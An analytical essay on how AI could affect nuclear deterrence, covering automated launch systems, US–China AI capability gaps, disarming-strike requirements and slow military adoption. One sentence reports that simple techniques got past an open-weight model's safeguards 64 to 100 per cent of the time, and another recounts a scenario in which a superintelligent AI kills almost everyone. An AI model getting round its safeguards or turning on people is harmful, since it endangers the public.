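Perimetr was less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. Horowitz reports that, by most accounts, the system would contact the Soviet General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If no one answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

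Giving officers standing orders to retaliate, or automating the launch, deters an attack by making it pointless to kill the leadership. Suppose ten submarine commanders have authority to fire if their country is destroyed, and each independently has an even chance of doing so. The chance that at least one fires is 99.9 per cent. These arrangements also answer an old doubt about nuclear threats, that a leader whose cities have already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying someone else's. An officer with standing orders might fire anyway, and an automated system would not make that calculation. However, the arrangements deter a rival only if the rival knows about them.

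Guaranteed retaliation arguably makes a crisis safer. A president who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is real, so he is less likely to fire on a false alarm for fear of losing everything in ten minutes.

But measures that make retaliation more certain usually make an accident more likely too. If each of the ten commanders had a one in 10,000 chance per year of firing without good cause, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about one in 1,000. Winter-Levy names delegation as one of several protective steps that raise the risk of accidents. The others include driving mobile launchers faster and reducing radio contact so that an enemy has less to intercept.

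Goldstein and Salib describe the most extreme version, a system that launches the arsenal unless someone sends a cryptographic code at regular intervals to stop it. Cutting the links in an ordinary command network prevents a launch, but cutting them in this system would cause one. An attacker would therefore have a strong reason to leave the network alone.

The accident risk is correspondingly severe. A system that needed a code every 12 hours would need 730 a year. If each code had a one in 100,000 chance of not getting through, the system would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of launching by mistake in any year and about 20 per cent over 30 years. Engineers could require several missed codes in a row, which would make a random fault almost harmless. But a severe solar storm, a faulty software update or a coup might block them all, as might a third country or a terrorist group that wanted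 a war. Waiting for several missed codes would also give the attacker more time to find the missiles and destroy them before the system could launch them.

Goldstein and Salib's other extreme proposal is a hidden stockpile that a state would detonate where it lay. In most models of nuclear winter, the cooling comes mainly from the soot of burning cities, so bombs exploding in a remote desert might not produce it. The detonation would also threaten the state's own people and every neutral country, and an attacker who found the single site could eliminate the threat.

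### The temptation to automate

Horowitz mainly argues that a government confident in its second-strike capability would see little reason to put unproven AI in charge of early warning or launch decisions, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders has more to gain from a system that reacts faster than humans can. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States to use such a system. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers would fit the same pattern, because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than those of the United States.

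A state's type of government may also affect how far it automates nuclear launch. A dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer algorithms that would not disobey a launch order and would leave fewer people between him and the weapons. Democracies have signaled a different approach. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

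Keeping a human in the loop is a limited safeguard, because people can trust automated systems too much. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of passing on the alarm. An officer with a sophisticated AI might not have doubted it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. An AI for detecting nuclear attacks would be especially hard to trust, because its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks.

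Geist and Blumenthal predict that a world of deceptive "fog-of-war machines" would be "more jittery", since neither side could rule out that the other was hiding something. The false signals that protect one country's missile trucks could also confuse a rival's warning system, and if the rival had automated its response, nobody would check whether the signals made sense.

Horowitz expects the greatest danger soon after militaries adopt a new system, when they trust it more than its performance justifies. Later, after some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore its correct warnings. With experience, he thinks, their trust should better match how reliable the system is. He admits that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this in the nuclear field. He also gives a good reason to doubt the worst predictions: militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders dislike giving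 up control of them.

The Soviet Union developed Perimetr when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons, far more than an American strike could have been sure of destroying. It feared that nobody would be left to order their use. If the Soviet case is a guide, a state could hide its missiles extremely well and still be tempted to automate retaliation, unless it also trusted its bunkers, radio links and line of succession.

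## Near-equal access to AI as a condition of mutual vulnerability

A state that hides its missiles well can still lose its deterrent if a rival's methods of finding them improve faster than the state can respond. Several writers on AI strategy therefore think that deterrence depends more on how far apart the rivals are in AI than on whether anyone builds superintelligence. If China's AI were nearly as good as America's, China could work out what a new American sensor would reveal and change its forces before the sensor entered service, but if China were ten years behind, it might not understand the sensor at all. Delaney points out that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", so the United States would not become supreme simply by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

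For this argument to work, the gap has to stay small, and a small gap has to leave the rival enough time to respond.

### Why a rival might stay close

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. First, AI may improve without a sudden jump, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when China stayed about six months behind. Second, they think China could very likely steal the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it wanted to. Third, rivals could probably harden their nuclear systems enough to survive AI-enabled attacks. Hardening would also protect a state that had fallen far behind, so the third reason doesn't depend on near-equal access to AI.

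Training methods leak more easily than model weights. Pimpale notes that the weights may fill several terabytes, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed, whereas researchers take these methods with them when they change jobs. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, similar methods soon appeared in models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models.

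All these routes depend partly on how well the leader guards its work. Pimpale suspects that AI companies are close to one another largely because so much information leaks between them, and he can easily imagine that changing once governments treat AI secrets as national security secrets. A stolen model also goes out of date unless the thief can improve it or steal the next one.

Even a fully up-to-date copy of a model needs chips to run on. Delaney warns that China's shortage of computing power may keep it from competing even with the same models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If both countries ran the same model on all those chips, America could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. China could still protect its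 missiles if its countermeasures took much less work to design than the weapons they had to defeat. Netting over a road takes far less design work than a satellite network, but a submarine that is quieter in every sea may not take much less than the systems built to find it.

### Defence by the second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a broader case for parity in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest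 can fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters.

He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, prompt quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argues that a high probability of an attack partly failing would strongly discourage an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't expect the measures to make a biological war safe. Sceptics of a disarming nuclear strike similarly argue that the chance of some warheads surviving would discourage leaders from attacking.

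Buterin applies the argument to disease, hacking and persuasion, but not to nuclear forces. A nuclear power's task is easier than that of his defenders in that a deterrent may need only a few surviving missiles, while air filters have to protect most of a population. Its task is harder in that it has to keep up with the attacker's AI, because a decoy stops working once the attacker's software can recognise it, while an air filter works whoever is ahead.

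Buterin accepts that limit, writing that "defense is unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, and he considers a race to give one country or company a dominant AI dangerous in itself.

### What a disarming force would require

Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the best case against relying on parity. In his June 2026 article, he lists six things an attacker must achieve at once and argues that cost, not physics, has kept them out of reach. In his longer analysis, he also estimates how long some of them would take.

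| Requirement | What the attacker might use | Difficulty, in Pimpale's view |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Missiles fired on low paths from submarines near the coast, with jamming and cyberattacks | Feasible with mature technology |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | 2–4 years with a sufficient AI lead |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Feasible today, but the defender can respond within months |
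| Destroy silos | Fast, very accurate missiles | Known positions, but each needs almost a direct hit |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Cheap interceptors on the ground and in orbit | 3–5 years of construction |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Accurate missiles with very small warheads | Deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands |

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating desk work, even without better robots. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration takes 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent.

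Those figures don't support a tenfold saving. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut their manufacturing and launch costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale suggests how part of that cut might happen. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. His argument is convincing for small electronic parts but less so for interceptor silos, which cost about $21 million each, mostly for manual labour and materials.

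He estimates that 100,000 missile interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. This assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne and costs $100,000, and that launch costs fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. The same system would cost roughly $250 billion to $300 billion at today's launch price and the 1980s estimate for such interceptors, adjusted for inflation. More than half of the saving comes from reusable rockets, which do not depend on a lead in AI. A rival with its own cheap rockets could also launch weapons to attack the interceptors.

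Pimpale expects AI to make engineering much cheaper in the mid-2030s. He thinks a state would need another two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead to break out, so the finished force might not exist until the late 2030s. The AI he imagines is a tireless digital coworker, not necessarily a superintelligence, and he expects it to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. That forecast already looks slow, since leading models in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The drop in engineering costs could therefore come sooner, although satellites and interceptors would still take time to build.

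The longer analysis is more cautious than the article. Pimpale admits that nobody knows how much AI would help with mass production, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down. He also admits that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable. He agrees with defenders of parity that a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to gain, but disagrees with them about whether the lead will stay small.

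### Comparing the lead with the time to build

Suppose the leading state gets AI good enough to design a disarming force and then needs *A* months to build it. Its rival gets equally good AI *L* months after the leader did and discovers the programme after *N* months. If the rival's countermeasure needs that AI and takes *C* months to build, it will be ready in month

max(*L*, *N*) + *C*,

where max(*L*, *N*) is the larger of the two delays. The rival keeps its deterrent throughout if this is no later than month *A*.

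I assume that the attacker needs 36 months, which is within Pimpale's range, and that the rival discovers the programme after six. The table compares two ways the rival could respond. The 18 months for a fleet of decoy drones is my own illustrative figure. The 72 months for new submarines is the midpoint of Pimpale's estimate of five to seven years, which already assumes very advanced AI.

| AI lead | Decoy drones ready | New submarines ready |
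|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 24, 12 months early | Month 78, 42 months late |
| 7 months | Month 25, 11 months early | Month 79, 43 months late |
| 2 years | Month 42, 6 months late | Month 96, 60 months late |
| 5 years | Month 78, 42 months late | Month 132, 96 months late |

With these numbers, the drones arrive in time if the lead is 18 months or less. Cutting the lead from seven months to three makes almost no difference, because the rival can't respond to a programme it hasn't discovered. New submarines arrive too late even if there is no lead, so a state that relied on them would have to start building before it saw a threat.

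Some countermeasures need no advanced AI. Pimpale thinks a defender could hide its missile trucks under metal mesh and opaque fabric, and deploy decoys, within a few months. If this took four months, a defender that discovered the attacker's programme in month six would finish in month ten, even if it were five years behind in AI. The attacker's lead in AI matters most for countermeasures that have to respond to what its AI can do.

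Faster construction would make even a short lead more dangerous. If AI let both sides build ten times faster, the disarming force would take 3.6 months and the decoy drones 1.8. A rival that still took six months to discover the programme would find the force already finished, however good its own AI. Even if the rival knew of the programme from the start, it could safely be at most 1.8 months behind. If it were seven months behind, it would finish its drones in month 8.8, about five months too late. Buterin is right that the second-strongest AI would build quickly too, but the rival can't build at that speed until it has that AI.

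The attacker will also keep improving its weapons. Pimpale expects a state with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next one. The defender might then be repeatedly exposed, though having several kinds of nuclear force would help. If each of three kinds were exposed for three months a year, at random times, all three would be exposed together for only about six days a year. If each were exposed for nine months, the overlap would be about five months. A patient attacker could make things worse by holding back its improvements and introducing them all at once.

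### Whether months could become years

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up weapons development that would otherwise take decades. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which means research at more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times, a state with a seven-month lead would do almost six years of ordinary research before its rival reached the same starting point. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who evidently helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, raises this objection, arguing that once AI speeds up its own development, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability.

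If the rival followed the same path, it would make the same six years of progress seven months later, so the gap in time would not have grown. The gap could grow if the rival had too few chips to move as fast, or if the leader used its AI to sabotage the rival's. Pimpale also describes a flywheel effect, in which better AI helps its owner build still better AI, so even a small initial lead widens.

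The leader also has to turn its research into hardware. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take. If a weapons programme needed seven years of design and analysis and three of testing and construction, doing the design work ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 3.7. Even if design took no time at all, the programme would take three years. To finish inside a seven-month lead, the leader would also have to test and build at least five times faster, which might be possible if robot factories already existed.

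Software is the main exception. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download and that also had strong cyberattack abilities. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

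Five months is far too short to build a satellite network, but it might be long enough to plant malware in a rival's military software or to search a backlog of satellite photographs for missile trucks. So a lead of months seems most dangerous when an attacker already has the sensors, access and weapons it needs and lacks only the analysis.

### The measured gap between the United States and China

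Most public estimates of the gap compare closed models, which users can access only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. These estimates can roughly indicate America's lead because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and finds when a public closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

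The gap looks wider in hacking. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months for the research group Epoch AI, using the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports earlier tests of two other Chinese models by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other measurements.

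| Source | Date | What it compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

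All these lags are well below the 18 months in the worked example, but they depend on the test and the day. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given the model 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 53. By that measure, the best Chinese model was ahead of nearly every American one.

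The military gap could be larger than any of these figures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an American company might share such a model with its government long before releasing it. The United States could also run many more copies of its models than China. If China's progress relies partly on distillation, that progress may slow once American companies stop offering their best models to the public.

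The gap could also be smaller. China may have private models, and its armed forces have better recordings of their own submarines than any American company does. A country that is behind in general AI could be ahead in making those submarines hard to find. Public tests measure skills such as programming and reasoning, which matter for designing weapons, but they don't measure the ability to recognise a missile truck under netting. The gap also depends on how quickly each military puts its AI to use.

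In his longer analysis, Pimpale put the American lead at about seven months and said it could easily reverse. He thinks slower AI progress would favour China, which has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres. Measurements since then suggest the two countries are still close, but they can't show whether that would last if AI took over most AI research.

### Nuclear states without frontier AI

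*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes from the parity argument that a state unable to develop or use AI will eventually be destroyed by a mixture of advanced technology and economic pressure, even if it has nuclear weapons. The post argues that these weapons mainly buy time. An attacker's uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would succeed gives the defender a few more years to build forces that are harder to destroy. Those forces create more uncertainty and buy more time, until the rush of new technology slows down. A state with good AI can keep this up, but one without it gains nothing from the delay.

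The post compares AI to the intercontinental missile, whose components arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had owned a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. A large AI lead could create a similar situation.

The post's author expects China's deterrent to last longer than Russia's because China has good AI of its own and Russia does not. The author thinks Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies Russia with chips and advanced models. Pimpale also treats Russia mainly as a potential target. He expects its military to use open-weight models several years behind the frontier, since relying on another country's commercial AI would be a serious security risk.

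Current measurements make that forecast look pessimistic. Russia can download models that are only three to seven months behind the best public ones and run them on its own computers. But it may not have enough chips to run many copies, and a model built abroad could contain hidden flaws. Russia would also have a serious problem if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, which seems quite likely if those models became decisive in war.

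Russia could also build more missiles, launchers and submarines. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, because even a country with little AI knows how to make nuclear weapons in bulk. In time the leader might be able to add interceptors and sensors more cheaply than Russia could add missiles. A treaty might prevent that. He suggests the leader could guarantee its promises by putting recent missile designs or AI weights in escrow, to be released to the weaker state if the leader broke the treaty.

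The post's prediction that such states will "eventually" be destroyed seems too strong to me. It assumes that the leader keeps pressing its advantage and that technology keeps advancing too fast for the laggard to catch up. If progress slowed after a decade, a Russia that had survived until then could copy much of what the leader had done, so the time would have been useful. A leader might also hesitate to use its warheads and interceptors on Russia while China could still strike.

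The smaller nuclear powers can gain less time. The post notes that they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and that most depend more on other countries. China, for example, controls much of North Korea's supply of coal and food. Britain and France are better placed because they are American allies. NATO's treaty commits them to respond if China attacks the United States, so an attacker might have to disarm three countries at once, although Pimpale thinks it very unclear whether they would honor this commitment. They could probably use American AI to protect their submarines, but it is doubtful that this would help against the United States itself.

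The gap in AI capability between India and Pakistan may matter more to them than how far each trails the frontier. If both rely on the same open-weight models, neither gains much of an advantage in software, though India could afford more chips. If an ally gave one of them a much better model, the other's missiles could be at risk even while the United States and China remained evenly matched.

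## Slow military adoption as a reason disarming capability could not arrive suddenly

An AI lead of a few months is less dangerous if armed forces need years to turn a new idea into a usable weapon. Some sceptics therefore argue that the ability to disarm a nuclear rival would arrive gradually even if superintelligence arrived overnight. People or robots would still have to build, test and deploy the equipment, and the rival would probably notice some of this work. The argument is good for missile defence but much weaker for hacking and for analysing data the attacker already holds.

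### From a discovery to a working weapon

James Fearon argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that even if AGI had brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production processes and settle many small policy questions. A military would then have to make thousands more decisions before it could use the drones well. Fearon contrasts this with problems such as designing a drug or vaccine, where he thinks a solution can have real effects almost at once. But new drugs usually need years of trials, so the lag may be more general than he suggests.

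A possible advance in submarine detection shows what the steps might be. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, report that AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Their paper, which OpenAI published, draws on interviews with senior figures in national security. Superconductors can be used in extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, and a material that needed less cooling would be more practical at sea. The table lists the steps from finding such a material by computer to using it at sea.

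| Step | Why it takes time | What a rival might see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AI has to search through many candidate materials | Very little, if the work stays inside a data centre |
| Engineering | Chemists have to make the material, and engineers have to build a detector that survives salt water and pressure | Unusual purchases, or specialists who stop publishing |
| Testing | Waves, seabed rocks and solar storms all disturb magnetic readings, so the navy must try the detector in many conditions | Trials at sea |
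| Production | Factories need machines, materials, and workers or robots | New buildings and large orders for parts |
| Deployment | Ships or drones must carry thousands of detectors to the submarines' patrol areas | Activity in waters the rival watches closely |
| Training and doctrine | Crews must learn to recognise a submarine, and commanders must decide how to act on a contact | Exercises |

AI could shorten most of these steps, but physical limits set a minimum time for some. An underwater drone moving at 5 knots takes about 22 days to travel 5,000 kilometres. Training time might shrink the most, because if AI systems operated the drones, a single software update could train the whole fleet.

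Fearon also expects organisations to slow adoption, because people in different departments want different things and keep information to themselves. He says the limits on collective choice are as certain as the limit on travelling faster than light, and cites Arrow's theorem. The theorem proves that no rule for combining several people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is weak support for an argument about delay, because the theorem concerns whether a group's choices can be consistent and fair, not how long they take. It also leaves an exception for a group in which one person decides everything, so a government in a hurry could hand the whole programme to one official.

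### Golden Dome and the pace of American weapons programmes

US weapons programmes are good evidence of how long the whole process takes in peacetime. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects this figure to rise, because several programmes have postponed earlier milestones without changing their delivery dates. The Pentagon also has a faster track that should take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it started with immature technology, and some of those that GAO reviewed are ending without producing anything that troops can use. A weapon based on a recent AI discovery would also start with immature technology.

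Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, is the closest real example of an attempt to defeat a nuclear deterrent by interception. Its schedule has already slipped a long way. In May 2025 President Trump said the system would cost about $175 billion and be fully operational in about three years, according to Defense One's *Trump: Golden Dome to cost $175B, be ready in three years* (2025). Defence officials had said the space-based weapons alone would take at least five to seven years.

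The Pentagon now plans to build Golden Dome in two stages. By 2028 it intends to link existing systems into a defence against a "rogue" state or a surprise attack on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2035 it wants to add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors passed ground tests for space-based interceptors in August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. But General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress that the Pentagon would not produce the interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable, according to Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026).

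Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do what the president's original order described. Guetlein says CBO is pricing a different system from the one he is building, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design. CBO's version would need 7,800 interceptor satellites at $22 million each and nearly 1,600 replacements a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The replacements alone come to about 30 satellites a week, which no rival could overlook. A full-scale attack by a country such as Russia or China could still overwhelm the system, according to a CBO passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome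 estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*.

Funding is also in dispute. In November 2026 the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that a stopgap budget was not slowing the work, because Congress had already provided nearly $25 billion. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-off funding and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senators objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein had warned in August that the whole programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on funding. In April he had told senators that the greatest challenge was organisational, "not technical", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*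 (2026). He said this despite having "unprecedented authorities", so putting one official in charge hasn't removed the delays that Fearon describes.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post by an AI forecaster, uses Golden Dome to make the argument about delay. It says that even the three years the government originally promised would give a rival more than enough time to build extra warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield. The 2035 date strengthens the argument, since it gives Russia and China about ten years from the president's order in January 2025.

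But Golden Dome shows how a government behaves when it doesn't feel desperate. The Manhattan Project turned recent physics into a bomb in three years, from 1942 to 1945, and kept the work secret from the public, though Soviet spies found out. A government that thought it was about to win or lose a race to superintelligence might act more like the US government did in 1942. AI could also ease the dispute over cost. Pimpale predicts a price of $100,000 per interceptor, which is 1/220 of what CBO assumes for each satellite.

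### Armies that cannot absorb what they are given

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that political and institutional limits would remain even if the technical ones disappeared. A state would have to test its new weapons, rewrite its doctrine and change its bureaucracy. It would have to be especially careful when preparing a disarming strike, because it would have to rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the other side into firing first. He thinks nobody can know how long this would take, and that it would vary widely between states and leaders.

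Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that can't absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee thought that officials already had enough information about AI but did not yet believe it at a gut level.

The best-known general version of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Pruet and colleagues also quote the two as saying that AI might even slow science down if better predictions kept researchers attached to wrong theories. Against this, Pruet and colleagues cite a Microsoft goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and they judge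 that the case for faster science grows stronger every day. The argument about slow adoption doesn't depend on science slowing down, because even if AI made discoveries very quickly, most of them could still be held up by a lack of factories or funding.

One commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* complained that much of the writing on AI and nuclear deterrence still treats AI as a "normal technology", and that other national security experts agree AGI would be very important but won't consider an automated industrial base that grows exponentially. The complaint is fair when applied to the use of procurement statistics. GAO's 12-year average describes organisations run by people, and superintelligence might do much of those people's work. The average is also poor evidence of how fast an intelligence agency could start using a new model on computers it already owns.

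### Windows of vulnerability

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy says the danger then depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes before they adapt, the leading state could strike before its rival has repaired its defences. This window of vulnerability can also open without a fast takeoff if the rival is slow to respond.

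Slow adoption therefore helps deterrence only when it slows the attacker at least as much as the defender. In the earlier example, an attacker with a seven-month AI lead needs 36 months to build a disarming force, and the defender has its decoy drones ready in month 25. If bureaucracy and training delay each side by 12 months, the defender still finishes 11 months before the attacker. But if they delay only the defender, its drones arrive in month 37, and the attacker has one month in which to strike before they are ready. If the defender alone is delayed by two years, the attacker has 13 months.

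The Cold War provides an example of a slow defender. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviet Union was slow to change both its submarines' technology and how it used them. That slowness helps explain why the US Navy succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, although it never became good enough at this for a disarming strike. The Soviet Union took years to respond despite having a large navy and strong reason to care about the problem.

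The attacker may lose more time than the defender because it must make many new systems work together, while a defender may need only one good countermeasure, which could be as simple as netting over a road. But the attacker has chosen to start and knows what it is building, while a defender may first have to persuade its own government that the threat is real.

Nikita Lalwani thinks governments should prepare for a fast takeoff even if they consider it unlikely. She recommends hiring more officials who understand AI, bringing them together with nuclear experts, and checking nuclear systems now for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. These steps would cost little and shorten the time a defender needs to react.

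### Submarines that must last until the 2080s

Pruet and colleagues give the clearest example of slow adoption hurting the defender. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching a level planners would otherwise have expected in 2130. The US Navy would not yet have sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines on its first deployment. By the paper's estimate, the science would already be 50 years beyond what anyone had expected at the end of that submarine's service life, which implies retirement around 2080.

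The example is an illustration, and the paper does not forecast when such progress might happen. The example also concerns the state of science, which is several steps away from working sensors in the sea. The country hunting for submarines would have to get its new detectors through the same slow testing and procurement.

The side hunting submarines can, however, replace its equipment more often than the side operating them. The Space Development Agency, which buys American missile-tracking satellites, plans to order a new batch every two years and replace each batch about five years after launch. At that rate, it would go through about eight generations of satellites during one submarine's 40 years of service. These satellites don't look for submarines, but small underwater drones could have a similarly short life. Short cycles don't guarantee fast delivery, and the US Government Accountability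 Office warned in January 2026 that the agency might deliver its satellites late because it was overestimating how ready some of the technology was.

A navy can also protect an old submarine without replacing it, by using decoys or keeping it in guarded waters. If those measures failed, Britain would be the most exposed, because it carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI speeds up science, defence officials who assume the old pace will continue will order equipment that is obsolete before it enters service. That assumption would then be risky, even though the officials may believe it is cautious.

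### Steps that AI could skip or hide

A cyberattack requires almost none of the steps in the table. Once an AI has found a flaw and written the code to exploit it, a small team can use that code without new factories or ships. Malware meant for a secret network is hard to test, which might slow the attack but wouldn't make it more visible.

Mathematical discoveries can stay hidden even longer. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before anyone described it openly. A state whose AI found a way to break a rival's codes could do the same. Pruet and colleagues also note that until now science has needed so many people and so much money that rivals could see some of the work. If AI does the research inside a data centre, rivals will lose that warning.

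Rivals would have little warning if a new AI interpreted a backlog of satellite images. To measure how fast such a change could happen, Pruet and colleagues propose tracking "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A country that could cut this to a few days might have its commercial data centres searching satellite images before its rivals knew of the decision.

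Robot factories could also shorten the physical steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with factories that build more factories. The time saved would depend on how quickly the factories double. Increasing production a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year, two and a half years if each takes three months, and ten months if each takes one month.

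Such growth would be easy to see from space, but its purpose might be unclear. Most of the factories would presumably make civilian goods, and the rival might be building its own. A government could later switch some of them to weapons. At 5,000 underwater sensors a day, they would make 250,000 in 50 days, enough for the ocean-wide network described earlier. If drones took another three weeks to carry the sensors 5,000 kilometres, the network could be in place about ten weeks after the order. The defender could use its own factories to make decoys in that time, if it had any and noticed the switch.

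Fearon suspects that AGI's most important military effect will be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than anyone else's. He thinks this would depend more on solving political and organisational problems than on AGI itself. If he is right, the country with the best AI may not be the one whose defence industry gains the most efficiency.

### Which routes the delay covers

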